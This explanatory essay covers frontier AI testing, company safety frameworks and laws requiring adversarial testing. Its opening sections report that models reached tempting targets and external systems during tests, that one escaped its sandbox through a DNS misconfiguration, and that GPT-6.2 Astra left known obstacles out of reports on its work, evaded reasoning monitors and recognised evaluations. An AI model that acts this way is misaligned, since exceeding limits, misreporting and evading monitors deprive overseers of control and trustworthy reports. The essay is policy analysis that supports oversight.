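Some decisions have little to do with these levels. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Propensity tests examine this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so a high level of hacking ability would not by itself explain the decision.

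OpenAI had introduced this kind of check a few weeks earlier. It says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. One test placed models in a copy of the environment behind the Hugging Face attack, with the hardest tasks and some tempting targets nearby. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

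These tests can stop a model that behaves badly under observation, as they apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are less reliable for approving a model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline in alignment, which OpenAI's results don't rule out.

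### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

The summer's incidents all happened during tests or training, so a check just before release would have come too late. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that standard "aspirational".

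OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, with different protections for each:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | A sandbox with no live internet access | Restricted permissions, virtual machines and several network boundaries |
| **Internal use** | More of the internet, staff messages, code and company systems | Alignment tests before use, blocking of unsafe actions, live monitoring |
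| **Public release** | Whatever customers connect to it | Refusals, misuse filters, limits on who gets advanced access, monitoring of the model's own actions |

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain a very capable model. An incident on 20 September supported that view, when a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

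The risk rises when a model moves from research to internal use, because employees give it access to real systems. A separate review at that point makes sense, since a model that was safe in a sealed sandbox might not be safe with access to the company's code. The 35 seconds are less important than they sound, because the on-call staff who dismissed an alert before the Hugging Face attack did not think they needed to stop, so a faster way to stop would not have helped them.

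### The dispute over self-set thresholds

Critics object that the companies write these thresholds, judge whether their own models have reached them and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. In August, while its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's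 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The critics' best example is Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. However, the decision to pause now depends partly on how far ahead Anthropic is, so the same dangerous test result could lead to a pause in one month and not in the next, even though the model would be no safer.

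Still, the companies have sometimes chosen the stricter option. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, delayed parts of the model's development and later stopped training its best models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incident. These decisions suggest that the levels are not only for show, but they were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end the pauses.

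OpenAI has acknowledged pressure from competitors. On 30 November it proposed that the industry adopt common thresholds so that a cautious developer would not fall behind. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

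Perplexity would be hard to use as the basis for a shared rule. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Defenders of the present system point to published reports, government testing and outside evaluators. The reports do include unwelcome findings. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Outsiders can criticise such findings, as thezvi does, but they depend on the company to choose the tests and publish the results. Government testers can produce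 their own evidence. AISI's Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, but OpenAI still decided the rating.

The newest response is to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

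The terms give the evaluators some independence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's conditions for its team of six, who will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing anything it learns from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

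thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this is not the employee-level access that Altman promised. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

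The critics are right that the access is narrower than promised. This matters because staff messages would probably be the best record of an alert that someone saw and dismissed, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. The programme's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they also won't check whether OpenAI put a model at the right level for biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's leaders will still make that decision and choose what to do about the evaluators' findings.

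## Laws that require adversarial testing

In the European Union, companies that develop the most capable models have had a legal duty to test them adversarially since August 2025. American laws leave most decisions about testing to the companies and concentrate on what they must disclose. Four different duties are involved, and a company can meet one of them without meeting the others:

| Duty | What the company must do | Main examples |
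|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Run tests and keep a record of them | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| **Publish** | Disclose its safety plans or results | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| **Be audited** | Let outsiders check its work | Illinois' SB 315, the EU's Code of Practice |
| **Withhold** | Hold back a model whose risk is too high | The EU's Code of Practice |

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

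Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. Companies must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which explains how to comply, assumed that the article would cover only about 5 to 15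 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Article 55 does not define adversarial testing. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm CMS, quotes a related duty to describe any "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". Red teaming is therefore one example of adversarial testing under the Act, and a company's own staff may do the testing.

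The Act's term seems to cover both adversarial testing and capability testing as this reference defines them, because a company can't identify the risk of a biological attack just by counting refusals. The Act less clearly requires adversarial simulations, because its wording concerns tests "of the model", which could miss software flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

### What the Code of Practice adds

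The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for complying with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A company that follows the Code first identifies the risks its model could create. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, it must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The company then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies, so capability testing counts as a suitable method.

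Next, the company compares the results with risk tiers it defined and justified in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's AI Office receives a full report before release, and the public gets a summary.

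The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a lot in biology, where METR found that few people can run a laboratory trial. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

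The duty to withhold a model comes from the European Commission's fourth commitment, under which companies decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, so two companies could get the same test result and only one would have to stop. Setting the risk tiers in advance at least makes it harder for a company to change its definition after seeing the result.

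### What the Commission can enforce

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

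The power to evaluate models is probably the most important of these, because a regulator that sees only the developer's results can't easily tell whether good results come from a strong model or a weak test. Evaluating models takes skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that the best candidates would go to places like AISI if recruitment was slow and the office offered ordinary government pay.

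### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the definition of AI red teaming that NIST still uses. It required companies to give the government the results of red-team tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but did not forbid them to release a model that did badly on the tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

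In June 2026 Trump signed an order that partly revived the idea. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry. A month would be enough for many cyber range tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial would take longer, because that trial ran for eight weeks after a long preparation.

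The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
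- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do that by checking that alerts reach the right staff, without attacking the model or measuring what it can do. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

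### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

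SB 53 affects testing mainly by making companies' voluntary promises enforceable. It doesn't prescribe a test, but a company that promises one in its framework and then skips it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. The framework must explain how test results influence the decision to release a model, but the law does not ban the release of a dangerous one.

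The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

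Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their value for testing depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only confirms that the developer followed its own plan would approve a weak test if the plan called for one.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify models as safe, and its original version would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. If several certifiers competed for customers, developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient one.

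States can also weaken their laws, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A federal law could override state laws. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's sponsors released an outline of a revised version that would not override stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The technology industry wants one national standard because differing rules are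 expensive to follow. A Utah legislator objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### California's lawsuit over how OpenAI ran its tests

A company can also face legal action over how it tests. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make the company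 give up any profits from the practices.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings, which other companies' failures would not excuse.

The case exposes a gap in laws that focus on whether a company tests its models. The most informative capability tests are the hardest to contain, so a company that tests thoroughly to comply may create more danger than one that runs an easy test. Article 55 requires companies to secure the model and report incidents, but it does not mention containing tests. If Bonta wins, a court could impose containment rules on OpenAI without a new statute.

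### Should the law fix the method?

CSET warned in 2023 that a legal duty to red-team would be open to interpretation, and recent tests show that scores can depend heavily on the attack method. On *aiXamine*, Grok 4.1 scored almost perfectly against fixed jailbreaks but poorly against an adaptive method. A developer that reported only the first score could truthfully claim to have carried out and documented adversarial testing. ZEW, a German research institute, therefore proposed that independent third parties test models with systemic risk, so that the results would be reliable and standardised.

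Fixed methods would make it harder to choose an easy test, but they can go out of date within months. If a law had adopted the token limit that AISI used in February 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly have failed Zero Energy. The Code's lead drafters suggested reviewing it perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases, which would be too slow for a detailed list of tests.

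The EU has tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Article 55 calls for "standardised" methods that also reflect the "state of the art", although the best methods may have changed by the time a standard exists. The Code lets companies use less advanced methods only if these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. It also encourages alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. This is sensible, but it requires the AI Office to have staff who know enough to reject poor alternatives.

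ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is a planned technical specification on red teaming that will cover definitions, attack routes and ways to plan and run an assessment. Work began in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in August 2026. Its guidance will not depend on any particular technology, so it is unlikely to fix attack budgets or pass marks. Following it would not automatically count as compliance in the EU, because Article 55 gives that benefit only to European standards that the Commission has requested.

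It would be better for the law to specify what companies must report and leave most of the methods open. A developer would have to state which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts or tokens it allowed, who chose the tests and what result would have stopped the release. Regulators could then recognise an easy test without predicting the best one years in advance. Some of these details would help attackers, so the full report would have to go to the regulator, as it does under the Code. The public would still have to judge the tests from a summary.
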